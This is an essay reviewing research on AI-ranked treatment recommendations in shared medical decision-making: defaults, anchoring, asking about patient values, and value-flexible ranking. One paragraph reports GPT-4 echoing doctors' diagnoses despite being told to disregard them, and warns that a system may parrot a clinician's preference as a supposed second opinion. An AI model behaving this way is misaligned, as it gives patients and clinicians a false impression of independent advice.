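The safeguard in *Data over dialogue* is for the doctor to hold back the system's recommendation until the final phase of the conversation. But if the system ranks treatments by survival alone, a late recommendation could undo a careful discussion of the patient's values "in just a few seconds", as Hamann and colleagues put it.

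McDougall's proposal avoids this problem because it would rank treatments by the patient's values, whereas the advice in the German experiment ignored the preference the patient had just given. With a *w* of 0.5, Helen would see B ranked first, and if late advice is especially persuasive, it would persuade her to take the treatment that suits her. Asking for values first therefore offers little protection unless the system or the doctor uses the answer.

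### Boxes that are already ticked

Stronger evidence that presentation affects real choices comes from advance directives, documents in which people state what care they want if they become unable to decide. In *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*, Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues randomly gave 132 outpatients with incurable chest diseases, mostly of the lungs, one of three legally valid forms. One form had care aimed at comfort already ticked, another had care aimed at extending life ticked, and the third had nothing ticked. Patients could cross out a ticked option and choose another. A later trial, *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020), used the same design with 515 seriously ill patients.

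| Patients who chose comfort-oriented care | Comfort ticked | Nothing ticked | Life extension ticked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halpern and colleagues, 94 completed forms | 77% | 61% | 43% |
| *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days*, 264 completed forms | 63.5% | 49.5% | 37.5% |

Many patients in both trials never returned a form. Counting all of them as not having chosen comfort care reduces the gap between the two ticked versions from 34 points to 19 in the first trial, and from 26 points to 12 in the second. The forms changed what patients wrote down, but the second trial found no differences in the care patients later received or in their quality of life.

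The first trial also tested whether the form's influence could be undone. After patients had returned their forms, a researcher phoned them, explained how the other versions differed, read their choices back and asked whether they wanted to change anything. Only 2 of 95 reconsidered. One changed only the person he had appointed to make decisions for him, and the other never sent back a new form.

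McDougall could cite this as evidence that a later conversation comes too late. But the patients had already signed a legal document in front of witnesses, and the caller followed a script about defaults and did not explore their values. The patients may also have been content with either kind of care, since satisfaction was equally high in all three groups. Together, the phone calls and the sore throat experiment suggest that a discussion needs to happen before the patient commits to a choice, so the oncologists who explained side effects only after the decision did so too late.

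More thought might not have changed much either. In the trial *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support*, seriously ill hospital patients who were encouraged to deliberate stated much the same preferences as those who had to answer on instinct. However, the trial had no default option, so it didn't test whether deliberation can correct for a default's influence.

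A pre-ticked box is a stronger intervention than a place on a list because it takes effect unless the patient changes it, and patients may read it as a recommendation. In these trials the ticked option also came first, so the results can't show how much position contributed. A ranked list would work more like a default if the software also filled in an order for the top treatment and left the doctor to cancel it.

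### When the clinician sees the system's answer first

Even if Bob never shows Alice the ranking, it could affect what he tells her. Researchers have studied this kind of influence mainly in diagnosis, where they can compare the clinician's answer with a correct one.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI system's conclusions together with the image. The other eight recorded their own conclusions first and could revise them after seeing the system's. When the system flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%. This difference is consistent with anchoring, but it is small and the statistical evidence for it is weak. It came almost entirely from less serious findings. For findings that needed immediate care, the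 figures were 67% and 65%.

Vets who had recorded their own view before seeing the system's conclusions changed their minds on only 5% of the findings where they and the system disagreed. They avoided some of the system's mistakes this way, but also missed some of its corrections. On the findings with the most reliable correct answers, vets who saw the system's conclusions immediately were more accurate than those who recorded their own view first when the system was right (96% against 94%), and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%).

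Committing to a view first does not always make experts so stubborn. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made estimates from tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. The study measured the weight they gave to the advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI estimate − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely. The average was 0.51, so an expert who first said 40% and saw an AI estimate of 60% would typically end up at about 50%. The study calls this anchoring, but it could equally be learning, since averaging two independent estimates often reduces error. More worryingly, the experts gave the advice more weight under time pressure, which is common in consultations.

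*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, reports the most direct trial of whether it matters if doctors see an AI's opinion before or after forming their own. In late 2024 and early 2025, 70 American doctors worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had set up to compare its reasoning with the doctor's. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on average. Those who saw it after giving their own answers scored 82%, up from 75% without AI. The 3-point difference between the groups could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher.

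For diagnosis, seeing the machine's answer first can be an advantage. GPT-4 scored 87% by itself, so a doctor who moved towards its answer usually moved towards a better one. The systems of late 2026 are much stronger, which should increase the benefit. The same reasoning applies to the parts of a treatment ranking that don't depend on values, such as placing D below B, but not to the order of A and B, which depends on the patient's *w* however capable the system is.

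The trial also found anchoring in the other direction, with GPT-4 influenced by the doctor. In a sample of 58 cases, GPT-4's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had answered first, compared with 3% when GPT-4 had gone first, even though it had been instructed to disregard the doctor's input. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) report in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* that such input can make a system's advice better or worse. If Bob tells the system he favours chemotherapy and then asks for a ranking, it may repeat his own opinion, which he may then present to Alice as a second opinion.

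Advice about what to avoid can also affect what people choose. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), an AI system sometimes wrongly warned participants against good treatment plans for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The share who chose those plans fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. These warnings had less effect overall than the other forms of advice in the study. Participants could at least see and question the warnings, which they could not have done if the system had silently filtered out the plans.

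### Patients who ask an AI system before the appointment

The best evidence from real consultations is *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a month-long experiment at a large public hospital in China that covered more than 10,000 outpatient visits. The researchers randomly offered some patients a chatbot that asked about their symptoms before the visit and gave them personal guidance. Only 17% of those with access used it, but the offer still affected the decisions that followed, and each effect was in the direction of the chatbot's advice.

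So AI advice that a patient sees first can change real care, even when a doctor makes the final decision. However, the experiment compared access to the chatbot with no access, so it didn't test whether early advice has a different effect from late advice. The results could have come from patients who learned something useful and asked better questions, patients who deferred to the chatbot, or doctors who gave way to better-informed patients.

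Patients expect to be cautious about AI recommendations. *Lower trust in artificial intelligence than physicians coexists with high willingness* surveyed about 110 men under active surveillance for prostate cancer and asked how they would respond if an AI system recommended continued surveillance or treatment. Most would consider the recommendation but then consult a professional or do their own research. None would fully accept a recommendation for treatment, and only 2.8% would fully accept one for surveillance. These answers are reassuring, but they are predictions, and the people who watched a doctor praise one treatment were swayed without feeling that they had less say. *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, from November 2026, reports that the effect of AI tools on whether patients follow recommendations is still unclear.

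### The trial that nobody seems to have run

There appears to be no published trial in which researchers randomly assigned real patients to discuss their values before or after seeing a machine's ranking. Hamann and colleagues varied the order with real patients, but the advice came from a doctor and the drugs were imaginary. Everett and colleagues varied the order of human and machine opinions, but their participants were doctors working on written cases. The Chinese experiment involved real patients and real decisions but did not vary the order.

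Results from imaginary choices may apply only partly to real ones. Following bad advice in a questionnaire has no consequences, so people may do it more readily than they would with their own health. But a frightened patient facing a doctor she has known for years may find it harder to disagree than a student at a computer would. The advance directive trials and the Chinese experiment make it likely that recommendations and defaults influence real decisions too. It is much less certain that late advice influences real decisions more than early advice does.

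A useful trial would need at least three groups. The first would see treatments ranked by survival and then discuss their values. The second would discuss their values and then see the same ranking. The third would discuss their values and then see a ranking based on them. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the order matters, and comparing the last two would show whether basing the ranking on patients' values helps.

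The researchers would also have to measure how strong patients' preferences were before they saw any ranking. The two drugs in the German experiment differed in side effects such as tiredness and a dry mouth, so some of the patients who switched may hardly have minded which one they took. Those patients would be more like the patient with a *w* of 0.25, who has little to lose by choosing A, than like Helen.

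## Whether patients can state their values before they know the options

A trial that asked patients about their values before showing them a ranking would need patients who could answer, and there is good reason to doubt that all of them can. Someone who has just learned she has cancer may never have considered how much numb fingers would matter to her compared with a recurrence. If she works out what she wants by learning what the treatments do, she can only improvise an answer when a doctor asks too early, and a system that ranks the treatments by that answer makes it look much firmer than it is. This is the most serious objection to asking about values first, and it comes from research on shared decision-making itself.

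### Preferences that form along the way

A good deal of psychology suggests that people don't simply hold preferences and report them when asked. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people choose differently depending on whether they hear a success rate or the matching failure rate, which should make no difference to anyone with a settled preference. Another view is that people construct many of their preferences while they are deciding, from whatever the situation brings to mind. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff raised the doubt about existing preferences by putting the question "is there anything in there?" in the title of a 1991 paper on asking people for their values.

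Fagerlin, Pignone and colleagues accept much of this in *Clarifying values*, a 2013 review for the international standards on patient decision aids. They conclude that people facing new and complex decisions often have no stable or clear preferences, and they use prostate cancer as their medical example.

In *Patient-focussed decision-making in early-stage prostate cancer*, Feldman-Stewart, Brundage and colleagues (2004) interviewed 60 men one-to-one, using the interview as a decision aid. The interviewer presented information about the treatments and gave each man trade-off exercises to help him weigh the attributes that mattered to his decision. At several points, each man listed those attributes and rated the treatments. During the interview, 78% of the men changed which attributes they considered important, and 72% changed their ratings of the treatments.

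Fagerlin and colleagues overstate the result when they say "almost all" of the men changed attributes. They also report that the men had already discussed their cancer with a urologist and a radiation oncologist, which makes it more striking that their lists changed within a few hours.

The percentages don't separate two kinds of change. A man who adds bladder control to his list after hearing that surgery can damage it probably cared about it all along but didn't know it was at risk. Another man may have discovered that he minds incontinence less than he first thought, which is closer to what psychologists mean by constructing a preference. Because every man had the same interview, the percentages also can't show how many would have given different answers simply because they were asked twice.

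A change in a patient's rating doesn't always change which treatment suits her best, either. In the invented example of treatments A, B and C, Helen could move from a *w* of 0.3 to a *w* of 0.8 and B would still be her best option. But suppose that before anyone has explained the side effects, she says she would give up a point of survival to avoid a point of harm (a *w* of 1), and that she settles on 0.5 once she understands them. A system that used her first answer would rank C first, ahead of B, the treatment she would choose on reflection.

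Feldman-Stewart and colleagues also followed up with the men when they made their actual decision and again three months later. Men whose preference for their favoured treatment over the next best option had grown over time were the most likely to stick with their choice and the least likely to regret it. This fits the psychologist Henry Montgomery's theory that people pick an early favourite and then look for ways to neutralise its disadvantages.

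If patients decide like this, the objection is also a problem for ranking treatments first. The treatment at the top of the list could easily become a patient's early favourite. She could come to prefer it and never regret choosing it, even though she first favoured it only because of somebody else's weights. The less settled her preferences are at the start, the more the ranking can shape them.

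### When clinicians ask about values

Most designers of decision aids have sided with the objection. Fagerlin and colleagues drew on a survey of 61 values clarification methods, which are exercises that help patients work out what matters most to them in a decision. In 85% of cases, patients did the exercise after receiving the information. The most common kind, used in 46% of cases, asked patients to consider pros and cons, which they can do only for treatments they know about.

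The 85% figure describes what designers did and isn't evidence that their order works better. Fagerlin and colleagues left open whether patients should do such an exercise before, during or after the consultation, though they suspected it might be least useful afterwards, since the patient may have no chance to tell the doctor what she has worked out. Trials comparing decision aids with and without these exercises had mixed results. Some evidence from outside health care also suggests that weighing pros and cons makes people concentrate on whatever is easiest to put into words, which may not be what matters most to them, and asking later would not prevent this.

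For decisions with many options, the review raises the possibility of finding out which attributes a patient cares about and presenting only the treatments that match. A recommending system could do this easily. But Fagerlin and colleagues point out that patients need to know enough about the options to realise that an attribute is relevant.

Glyn Elwyn's three-step model of the consultation, which many training programmes have used, changed on this point. In the 2012 version, which Elwyn and others published in *Shared decision-making*, the steps are choice talk, option talk and decision talk, as in the proposal from *Data over dialogue*. The clinician helps the patient explore preferences in the last step. Elwyn and his co-authors argue that uninformed patients cannot assess what is important to them, so the consultation should take them from "initial" to "informed" preferences.

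*A three-talk model for shared decision making* (Elwyn, Durand and colleagues, 2017) revised an earlier model after comments from 19 key informants, 153 people with an interest in the field and 316 doctors. Some readers had found it odd that the earlier model did not mention goals. The new first step, "team talk", includes asking about the patient's goals, partly because these help to identify which options are worth discussing. The clinician asks again in the last step, and the suggested wording is "Tell me what matters most to you for this decision". Only 7 of the 153 respondents identified themselves as patients, so the revision mostly reflects what professionals believe patients can usefully say at the start.

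In *Re-engineering shared decision-making*, Gillick (2015) gives goals a larger role, proposing that physicians first clarify the patient's underlying state of health, then elicit and prioritise the patient's goals, and finally help translate those goals into treatment options. In a blog post about the paper, Gillick describes trying for decades to involve patients in decisions and running into the obstacles that Tversky and Kahneman had identified. Gillick's proposal requires less of patients, who no longer have to compare treatments before saying what they hope for.

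The idea has caught on particularly for people with several long-term illnesses, who might otherwise face a separate set of options for each one. *Development of a conversation approach for practice nurses* notes that models of shared decision-making often neglect goals, although setting quality-of-life goals seems to be a precondition for prioritizing options in chronic care. *Goal-Based Shared Decision-Making* (2019) adds three levels of goals to Elwyn's model. The 2017 paper distinguishes similar levels: managing the illness, getting through daily tasks, and reaching more fundamental goals, such as Alice's hope of seeing her granddaughter born.

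The Center for Practical Bioethics argues in *Goals of Care* (2015) that in advanced illness, the patient's goals should drive shared decision-making rather than be just one part of it. The Serious Illness Conversation Guide, from the American research centre Ariadne Labs, turns a similar idea into a script. The clinician asks what the patient understands about the illness and shares the likely outlook, then asks about the patient's goals and fears, and how much they would go through for the possibility of more time. The clinician makes a recommendation only after asking these questions.

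| Approach | When the clinician asks about values | What the patient has heard by then |
|---|---|---|
| Elwyn's model, 2012 | In the last step | The options, with their benefits and harms |
| Elwyn's model, 2017 | Goals in the first step, and what matters most for this decision in the last | At first only that there is a choice, later the options |
| Gillick | Before discussing treatments | Her state of health |
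| *Goal-Based Shared Decision-Making* | When setting goals, before matching treatments to them | Her conditions |
| Serious-illness conversations | Before recommending treatment | The likely course of her illness |

These approaches differ on whether the patient should hear about the treatments before talking about what matters to her. None has the clinician rank the treatments first.

Real consultations are less orderly. Clinicians interviewed for *Examining How Technology Supports Shared Decision-Making in Oncology Consultations* recognised Elwyn's steps but said they did not separate option talk from decision talk, and one called them the same process. *How shared is decision-making in multidisciplinary tumour conferences with patient participation?* reports that option talk made up 78% of what was said at meetings where specialists discussed cases with the patient in the room, decision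 talk 17% and team talk 5%. In the 2017 model, clinicians ask about goals during team talk, so these meetings left little room for that question.

### What a patient can say early

A clinician can describe the options before asking for the patient's values, and still ask before the options are ranked. The research on constructed preferences is an objection only to asking before the options are described, so people who favor asking before the ranking can largely accept it.

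Patients can state broad goals before they know the options. Alice can tell Bob that she wants to be alive for her granddaughter's birth without knowing anything about chemotherapy. A man can say that he wants to stay in his own home, or that he dreads being a burden. But nobody can sensibly state a trade-off such as *w* in advance. Helen has to know what a treatment's lasting side effects are like, and roughly how likely they are, before she can say how much survival she would give up to avoid them.

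The patient does not need to know which treatment someone else has ranked first. Her doctor could tell her the chances of survival and lasting harm for A and B, without naming the treatments, and ask which combination she would prefer. Those figures are all the information that the objection says she needs. A ranking would add only someone else's view of how to weigh them, and the doctor is trying to find out hers.

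The distinction has limits, because broad goals often don't settle the choice. A patient may sincerely say "I want as much good time as I can get," but that goal is compatible with A, B and C. A system that ranked them from that sentence would have to choose the weights itself, so the patient's doctor would still need to ask about trade-offs later.

Patients also need some information before they can state broad goals. Gillick has the physician clarify the patient's state of health before asking about goals, and serious-illness conversations begin with the prognosis, because someone who expects to be cured will hope for different things from someone who knows she has a year to live. If Alice believed she had ten years to live, she might not mention the birth.

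The idea that goals are steadier than trade-offs is also an assumption, though a plausible one. Fagerlin and colleagues seem to partly share it, since they say a good exercise can help patients retrieve relevant values from long-term memory. But the prostate cancer study tracked attributes and treatment ratings, so its results don't show whether the men's broader hopes stayed the same. Illness may well change those too. The sensible precaution is to treat an early answer as provisional and ask again once the patient has heard about the options, as in Elwyn's 2017 model. Software that used the early answer would then have to produce a new ranking if the answer changed.

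### Help from the clinician

If preferences form during the consultation, the clinician is likely to influence them, whether or not she means to. Alan Cribb and Vikki Entwistle, who write on the ethics of health care, take this as a reason for clinicians to help openly. *Reconciling the theory and reality of shared decision-making* (Brown and Salmon, 2018) summarises Cribb and Entwistle's argument that patients' stated preferences are sometimes reluctant, half-formed or changeable, so a clinician who simply acts on them may not be serving the patient's autonomy. They think clinicians should work with patients, supportively but critically, to develop preferences the patients have thought through.

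Cribb and Entwistle rely on a relational idea of autonomy, in which a preference can be a patient's own even if her doctor helped to shape it. In their model, as in other broad models of shared decision-making, it is hard for an outsider to tell whether the doctor helped the patient find her own view or talked her into his.

Brown and Salmon's partial answer is to examine the patient's reasons. A woman with early breast cancer might say that she wants a mastectomy because removing more tissue gives her a better chance of survival. That is generally false, so her doctor can correct her, and she may then prefer the smaller operation. If she says instead that only the most drastic treatment would reassure her, the doctor has no factual error to correct, but can ask whether she has considered the risks of surgery and whether the reassurance would be worth them by her own standards.

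Brown and Salmon go further and would let clinicians lead, sometimes quite firmly, when the clinicians judge a patient's reasoning unreasonable. They recognise that clinicians can be wrong about patients' priorities and say that leadership should be proportionate. But a doctor who finds it unreasonable to want drastic treatment for peace of mind may only be less anxious than the patient. The safer part of their proposal is the questioning, which resembles the Emanuels' interpretive model.

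Such help gives the patient reasons she can examine and reject. If Bob asks Alice whether she might be too ill to enjoy the birth, she can tell him that she would want to be there in a wheelchair if necessary, and both of them learn something. A list with palliative care at the top gives her a conclusion without the reasoning, when she is least able to judge it. So Cribb and Entwistle's account does not support ranking first, although it does undermine any version of values first in which the patient fills in a form and the doctor treats her answers as final.

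### Asking before the appointment

Two Dutch studies tested what happens when cancer patients think about their values before they see the oncologist.

van Lent, van Weert and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Shared Decision-Making in Early Phase Clinical Trials and Palliative Care*, studied people with advanced cancer whose doctors had referred them to discuss an early-phase trial. Such trials mainly test whether a new drug is safe, so there is no evidence yet that it works, and the alternative may be palliative care alone. Few decisions depend more on what the patient wants from the time that is left.

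Before the consultation, patients received a link to an online tool in which they took a "virtual walk" with invented patients facing the same choice. These characters told stories about topics such as dependence, hope and relationships, and the tool prompted patients to reflect on their own views. Visits to the tool lasted almost 20 minutes on average. Ten oncologists also took a communication course, which included feedback on a recording of one of their consultations. The researchers compared patients seen before these changes with patients seen afterwards.

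| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Oncologists' effort to share the decision (0 to 100, higher is better) | 28.8 | 38.5 |
| Patients' decisional conflict (0 to 100, lower is better) | 30.0 | 29.4 |
| Patients' uncertainty about their own values (0 to 100, lower is better) | 36.6 | 36.2 |
| Length of consultation in minutes | 36.8 | 38.2 |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. Oncologists improved on every step that observers scored, including asking about goals and drawing out preferences. Consultations took hardly any longer, which answers a common practical worry about raising values early. But patients did not participate more actively than before, and they were no clearer about what mattered to them.

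The study combined the tool with the course, so it can't show which of them helped. Oncologists scored higher in the 80 consultations where somebody mentioned the tool than in the 49 where nobody did, but the better communicators may have been more likely to bring it up. A patient who knows what she values can still be torn if no treatment offers it, and Van Lent and colleagues suggest that decisional conflict may be hard to reduce when all the options are unwelcome.

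The other study concerned radiotherapy before surgery for early-stage rectal cancer. The radiotherapy makes the tumour less likely to return in the same place, but makes faecal incontinence and sexual problems more likely. In *Patient explicit consideration of tradeoffs in decision making about rectal cancer treatment* (2019), Pieterse, Kunneman and colleagues gave some patients an online exercise to do at home, usually a couple of days before they saw the radiation oncologist.

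The exercise matched the distinction between information and ranking almost exactly. It explained the three outcomes in plain language, with realistic chances, such as 35 to 65 in 100 for incontinence, and stated that survival would be the same whatever the patient preferred. Patients then made ten choices, each between two combinations of outcomes, and the software selected each new pair to be difficult for that patient. At the end, patients saw how much weight they had given to each outcome. The exercise never named or suggested a treatment.

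Newly diagnosed patients can answer questions about trade-offs when they know only the possible outcomes, but 14 of the 28 who gave an overall opinion found the exercise difficult to understand or distressing. Those who completed it were no clearer about their values afterwards than other patients, and only 5 of 34 said it had influenced the decision.

They did report less regret six months later, scoring 18 out of 100 compared with 33 among the other patients. This result is weak because the researchers had to abandon random allocation partway through, and because 74 of the 103 patients in the comparison group did not return the six-month questionnaire, so the researchers estimated the missing data statistically. By 12 months the difference had shrunk and could have been due to chance.

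According to Pieterse's summary in *Patient explicit consideration of tradeoffs*, doctor and patient usually decide about radiotherapy at the first visit to the radiation oncologist. Yet the oncologists reported that somebody had reached a tentative decision before the visit in 129 of 131 cases. In 92% of these cases, the referring doctor, the tumour board (a meeting of specialists who discuss each case) or both had made the tentative decision. The patient had taken part in the other 8%. The final decision matched the tentative one in 120 of the 129 cases, and 122 of the 131 patients were to have radiotherapy.

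Intensive care has a similar problem. *Study: Shared Decision-Making Occurs Too Late* (2019), a news report on research led by Jacqueline Kruser, describes an analysis of 52 patients' records. Staff usually documented involving the patient or family in treatment decisions only once the available treatments were failing. Earlier conversations may have gone unrecorded, but the next doctor to open the record would not have known about them.

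The rectal cancer patients had thought about their values before the consultation and after the decision. A recommending system could easily make this more common, since hospitals have already used systems such as OncoDoc2 in team meetings on breast cancer. If the software ranks treatments at the tumour board, asking the patient two days before her appointment is too late. Her referring doctor would have to ask, when she may know little beyond her diagnosis. That doctor could still ask about her broad goals and send her answer to the board with her scans, leaving the trade-offs until she has heard what the treatments might do to her.

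## Rankings calculated from the patient's own priorities

Once a patient knows what the treatments might do to her and has said how much survival she would give up to avoid lasting harm, a system could rank the treatments by her answer. McDougall proposed such systems and called them "value-flexible" because their recommendations can change with each patient's values. Given the same medical evidence, such a system would list treatment B first for Helen, but treatment A first for a patient who cared only about disease-free survival.

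### Value-flexible and value-sensitive design

McDougall adapted value-sensitive design, an approach to technology from the 1990s. Its practitioners ask whose values a product affects and what to do when those values conflict. They also study how people use the product in real settings and look for technical features that support the values they identify.

McDougall thought they had concentrated on values that a group shares. The designers of a care robot, for example, might build in attentiveness and responsibility, because good care for any patient requires both. Shared values don't help rank A, B and C, since reasonable patients disagree about how much weight to give survival.

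This contrast is slightly overstated. *About VSD*, a statement by proponents of Value Sensitive Design, says the approach covers individuals as well as groups and societies. McDougall herself found a precedent in the field, an urban planning simulation whose designers refused to favour any side in local disputes. Each party could say what it cared about most and compare the plans accordingly.

Debrabander and Mertes seem right to fit value flexibility into the older approach. A hospital can adopt, as a shared value, that its software should respect patients' autonomy, and ranking treatments by each patient's priorities is one technical way to do that.

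McDougall left open how such a system would work in the clinic, whether it could follow a patient's priorities as the illness progressed, and whether it could help when doctor and patient disagreed.

### From answers to a ranking

Much of the calculation behind these rankings comes from multi-criteria decision analysis, a family of methods for comparing options that differ in several ways. The formula from the three-treatment example, survival minus *w* times harm, is a very simple case.

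The designers first choose which outcomes to compare. These should matter to the decision and should not overlap, according to *A Systematic Review of Quantitative Health Preference Methods to Support Value Clarification*, a 2026 report by van Til, Peay and colleagues for ISPOR, a professional society for health economics and outcomes research. Overlap distorts the result because the same harm counts twice. If a system counted all lasting harm twice, it would treat a patient with a *w* of 0.2 as if her *w* were 0.4, and would show her B first when it should show her A first.

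Next, someone enters the evidence on how each treatment performs. Machine learning can help a good deal by predicting outcomes for a patient of a particular age with particular illnesses. The patient's values play no part in this step.

The system then needs her weights, and the wording of the question can change the ranking. The simplest method is to ask for ratings. Suppose a patient rates the importance of survival as 10 out of 10 and the importance of avoiding lasting side effects as 5. The software could interpret these ratings in two ways, and she probably had neither in mind. It could set *w* to 0.5, which puts B first. Or it could apply her ratings to the whole range of each outcome, so that cutting harm from 40% to 5% is worth half as much to her as raising survival from 55% to 70%. She would then give up 7.5 points of survival to avoid 35 points of harm, so her *w* is 0.21 and A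 comes first.

Swing weighting avoids the ambiguity by stating the ranges. The patient imagines a treatment with the worst figure on each outcome, 55% survival and 40% harm, and says which she would first improve to its best figure. She gives that improvement 100 points and scores the other against it. Helen, whose *w* is 0.5, would reduce the harm first, because a drop of 35 percentage points in harm is worth 17.5 percentage points of survival to her, and survival can rise by only 15. She would give the improvement in survival about 86 points.

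A trade-off question measures *w* more directly. The software offers Helen a choice between A and B, and she picks B. It then lowers B's survival figure step by step until she switches to A, which she would do at about 57.5%. At that point she is giving up 12.5 points of survival to avoid 25 points of harm, a ratio of 0.5.

Other tools present a series of choices between hypothetical treatments and calculate the weights from the patient's answers, as the exercise for rectal cancer patients did. Van Til and colleagues found this adaptive method in 16 of the 50 studies they reviewed, more than any other method.

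People seem to like being asked to choose between treatments. In *Assessing patient preferences for medical decision making* (2025), 123 people tried five methods of stating their preferences about three possible treatments for an imaginary progressive disease. They rated PAPRIKA highest. It asks people to choose from pairs of treatments that differ in two respects, such as a more effective monthly infusion and a less effective daily pill. Dividing 100 points among the outcomes was simpler, but they found it less useful for expressing what they wanted. Most participants had a university degree, and those in poor health were more likely to find the methods too complex, which is a concern for tools meant for seriously ill people.

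### When the order is unstable

The ranking is quick to calculate, but it is harder to tell how much it depends on the weights. A patient may answer the questions carefully and still be unable to say whether her *w* is 0.2 or 0.3.

| *w* | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 62 | 61 | 54 | A, B, C |
| 0.3 | 58 | 59.5 | 53.5 | B, A, C |

The threshold between A and B, 0.24, falls inside her range of doubt. In swing weighting, she would give 100 points to the improvement in survival, and her score for the reduction in harm would then determine which option ranks first. A ranks first if that score is below 56 and B if it is above, but few people could explain why they had said 60 and not 50.

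A system that used the midpoint, 0.25, would put B first by a quarter of a point, which could look like a clear recommendation on the screen. It would be more honest to report that A and B are too close to separate on her answers, and that C comes third either way. The doctor could then talk with her about what living with the lasting side effects would be like, and leave C aside unless her answer changed a great deal. If she still couldn't decide, the wrong choice would leave her at most 1.5 points worse off by her own standards.

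Uncertain evidence can also make the order unstable. The threshold of 0.24 assumes that A's advantage over B in survival is exactly 6 points. If the trials showed only that the advantage was between 3 and 9 points, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.36. A patient who was sure that her *w* was 0.3 would still get an unstable answer. Helen's first choice would not change, because 0.5 is above that whole range and well below the 0.9 at which C overtakes B.

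The way patients are asked about their priorities can also affect their answers, as we would expect if people partly construct their preferences while answering. In a trial with men considering prostate cancer screening, a rating and ranking exercise increased the importance they gave to the risk of dying, while a series of choices slightly reduced the share who put it first. A developer can guard against this by asking in two ways and checking whether both produce the same first choice.

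### Whether the exercises help

Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021) included that trial in their update of the review by Fagerlin and colleagues. Both reviews have the main title *Clarifying Values*. The update looked for randomised trials of explicit exercises, in which patients do something, such as fill in a worksheet or talk through what matters, rather than just read about the options. It found 33 articles that tested 43 such methods.

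Eleven of the 43 trials reported the share of people who made a choice that conflicted with their own stated values. The exercises reduced that share by 4 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2 to 6), so about 25 people would have to do an exercise to prevent one mismatch. Multi-criteria decision analysis did better than the other methods.

Witteman and colleagues acknowledge a problem with using value congruence to evaluate multi-criteria analysis. The analysis shows people which option fits the values they have just stated, and value congruence measures whether they chose that option, so someone who simply chose the option shown would get a perfect score.

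In an earlier experiment by Witteman's team, people imagined having colon cancer and choosing between two operations. Rating what mattered to them brought their choices closer to their values only when they then saw which operation best fitted their ratings. The display may have helped them reason, or they may have deferred to it.

Regret is a better test because patients can't score well on it just by choosing the treatment the screen ranks first. In a trial with 156 men newly diagnosed with prostate cancer, an exercise of this type reduced regret, but only after a year had passed since treatment. However, 18 of the 43 trials used hypothetical decisions, so they couldn't measure regret about a real treatment.

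Van Til and colleagues were less encouraging, concluding that evidence on effectiveness was limited and mixed. They could not confirm an earlier finding that tools which tell patients more about their own preferences do more to align choices with those preferences. The two reviews differ in what they covered and how they analysed it.

| | Witteman and colleagues | van Til and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
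| Exercises covered | Any explicit exercise, including lists of pros and cons and open discussion | Only exercises that measure preferences in numbers |
| Studies | Randomised trials only | 50 studies, of which 9 were randomised trials |
| Analysis | Pooled the results where they could | Described the studies without pooling them |
| Main result | 4 points fewer mismatched choices | Less decisional conflict in 3 of 7 controlled studies |

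An effect of 4 percentage points is very hard to detect without pooling studies. Suppose that 20 in 100 people choose against their values without an exercise and 16 in 100 do so with one. A trial would need about 1,450 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The studies in the ISPOR review had 156 participants on average. If the benefit is real but small, most studies of that size will miss it, and a reviewer who reads them one at a time will call the evidence mixed.

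The two conclusions are compatible. The exercises probably help a little on average, but nobody yet knows which kind is best. It is also unclear how well the results apply in the clinic, because only 10 of the 50 studies in the ISPOR review involved patients facing the decision at the time. Eighteen of the tools come closest to what McDougall had in mind, because they told people how well real treatments suited them, with phrases such as "your best match is…".

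### The knee trials

Surgeons have tested a related tool on patients with osteoarthritis of the knee, who can choose between a knee replacement and treatments such as exercise and weight loss. *Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material* (Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial with 129 patients. Those who used the AI-enabled aid made better-quality decisions than those who received only educational material, and reported more shared decision-making, greater satisfaction and better knee function.

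A larger trial from the same clinic has followed that early result. Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues (2025), in *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care*, analysed 201 patients. The control group again received only education. The other group also answered questions about their preferences and received personal predictions from a model trained on more than 700,000 knee replacements.

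| Outcome | AI-enabled aid | Education only |
|---|---|---|
| Decision quality (higher is better) | 84.4 | 71.4 |
| Regret after 6 to 9 months (lower is better) | 18.2 | 27.2 |
| Treatment matched the patient's preference | 91% | 76% |
| Knee function after 6 to 9 months (0 to 100, higher is better) | 69.5 | 47 |

This time the two groups had similar ratings for shared decision-making, satisfaction, appointment lengths and rates of surgery. The 22-point difference in knee function is hard to explain. The conversation aid did not change how many people had the operation, so it could hardly have improved knee function that much unless it greatly improved the choice of who had it. Patients and surgeons also knew who had used the aid, which may have influenced some of the answers.

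Neither trial settles whether value-flexible rankings work. In the 2025 version, the AI predicted only the benefits and risks of surgery. Patients separately rated how much lasting pain relief they wanted, how ready they were to take time off to recover, and how much surgical risk they would accept. A report listed those answers next to the predictions, but the software didn't weight the answers or rank the treatments, so patients and surgeons had to combine the two themselves. Because the same group received both the predictions and the preference questions, the trial can't show which one helped.

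*An AI-based patient-specific clinical decision support system for OA patients choosing surgery* (Kastrup, Bjerregaard and colleagues, 2023) describes the plan for a Danish randomised trial of a similar system. A trial closer to McDougall's proposal would give every patient the same predictions and questions but show only half of them a ranking calculated from their answers.

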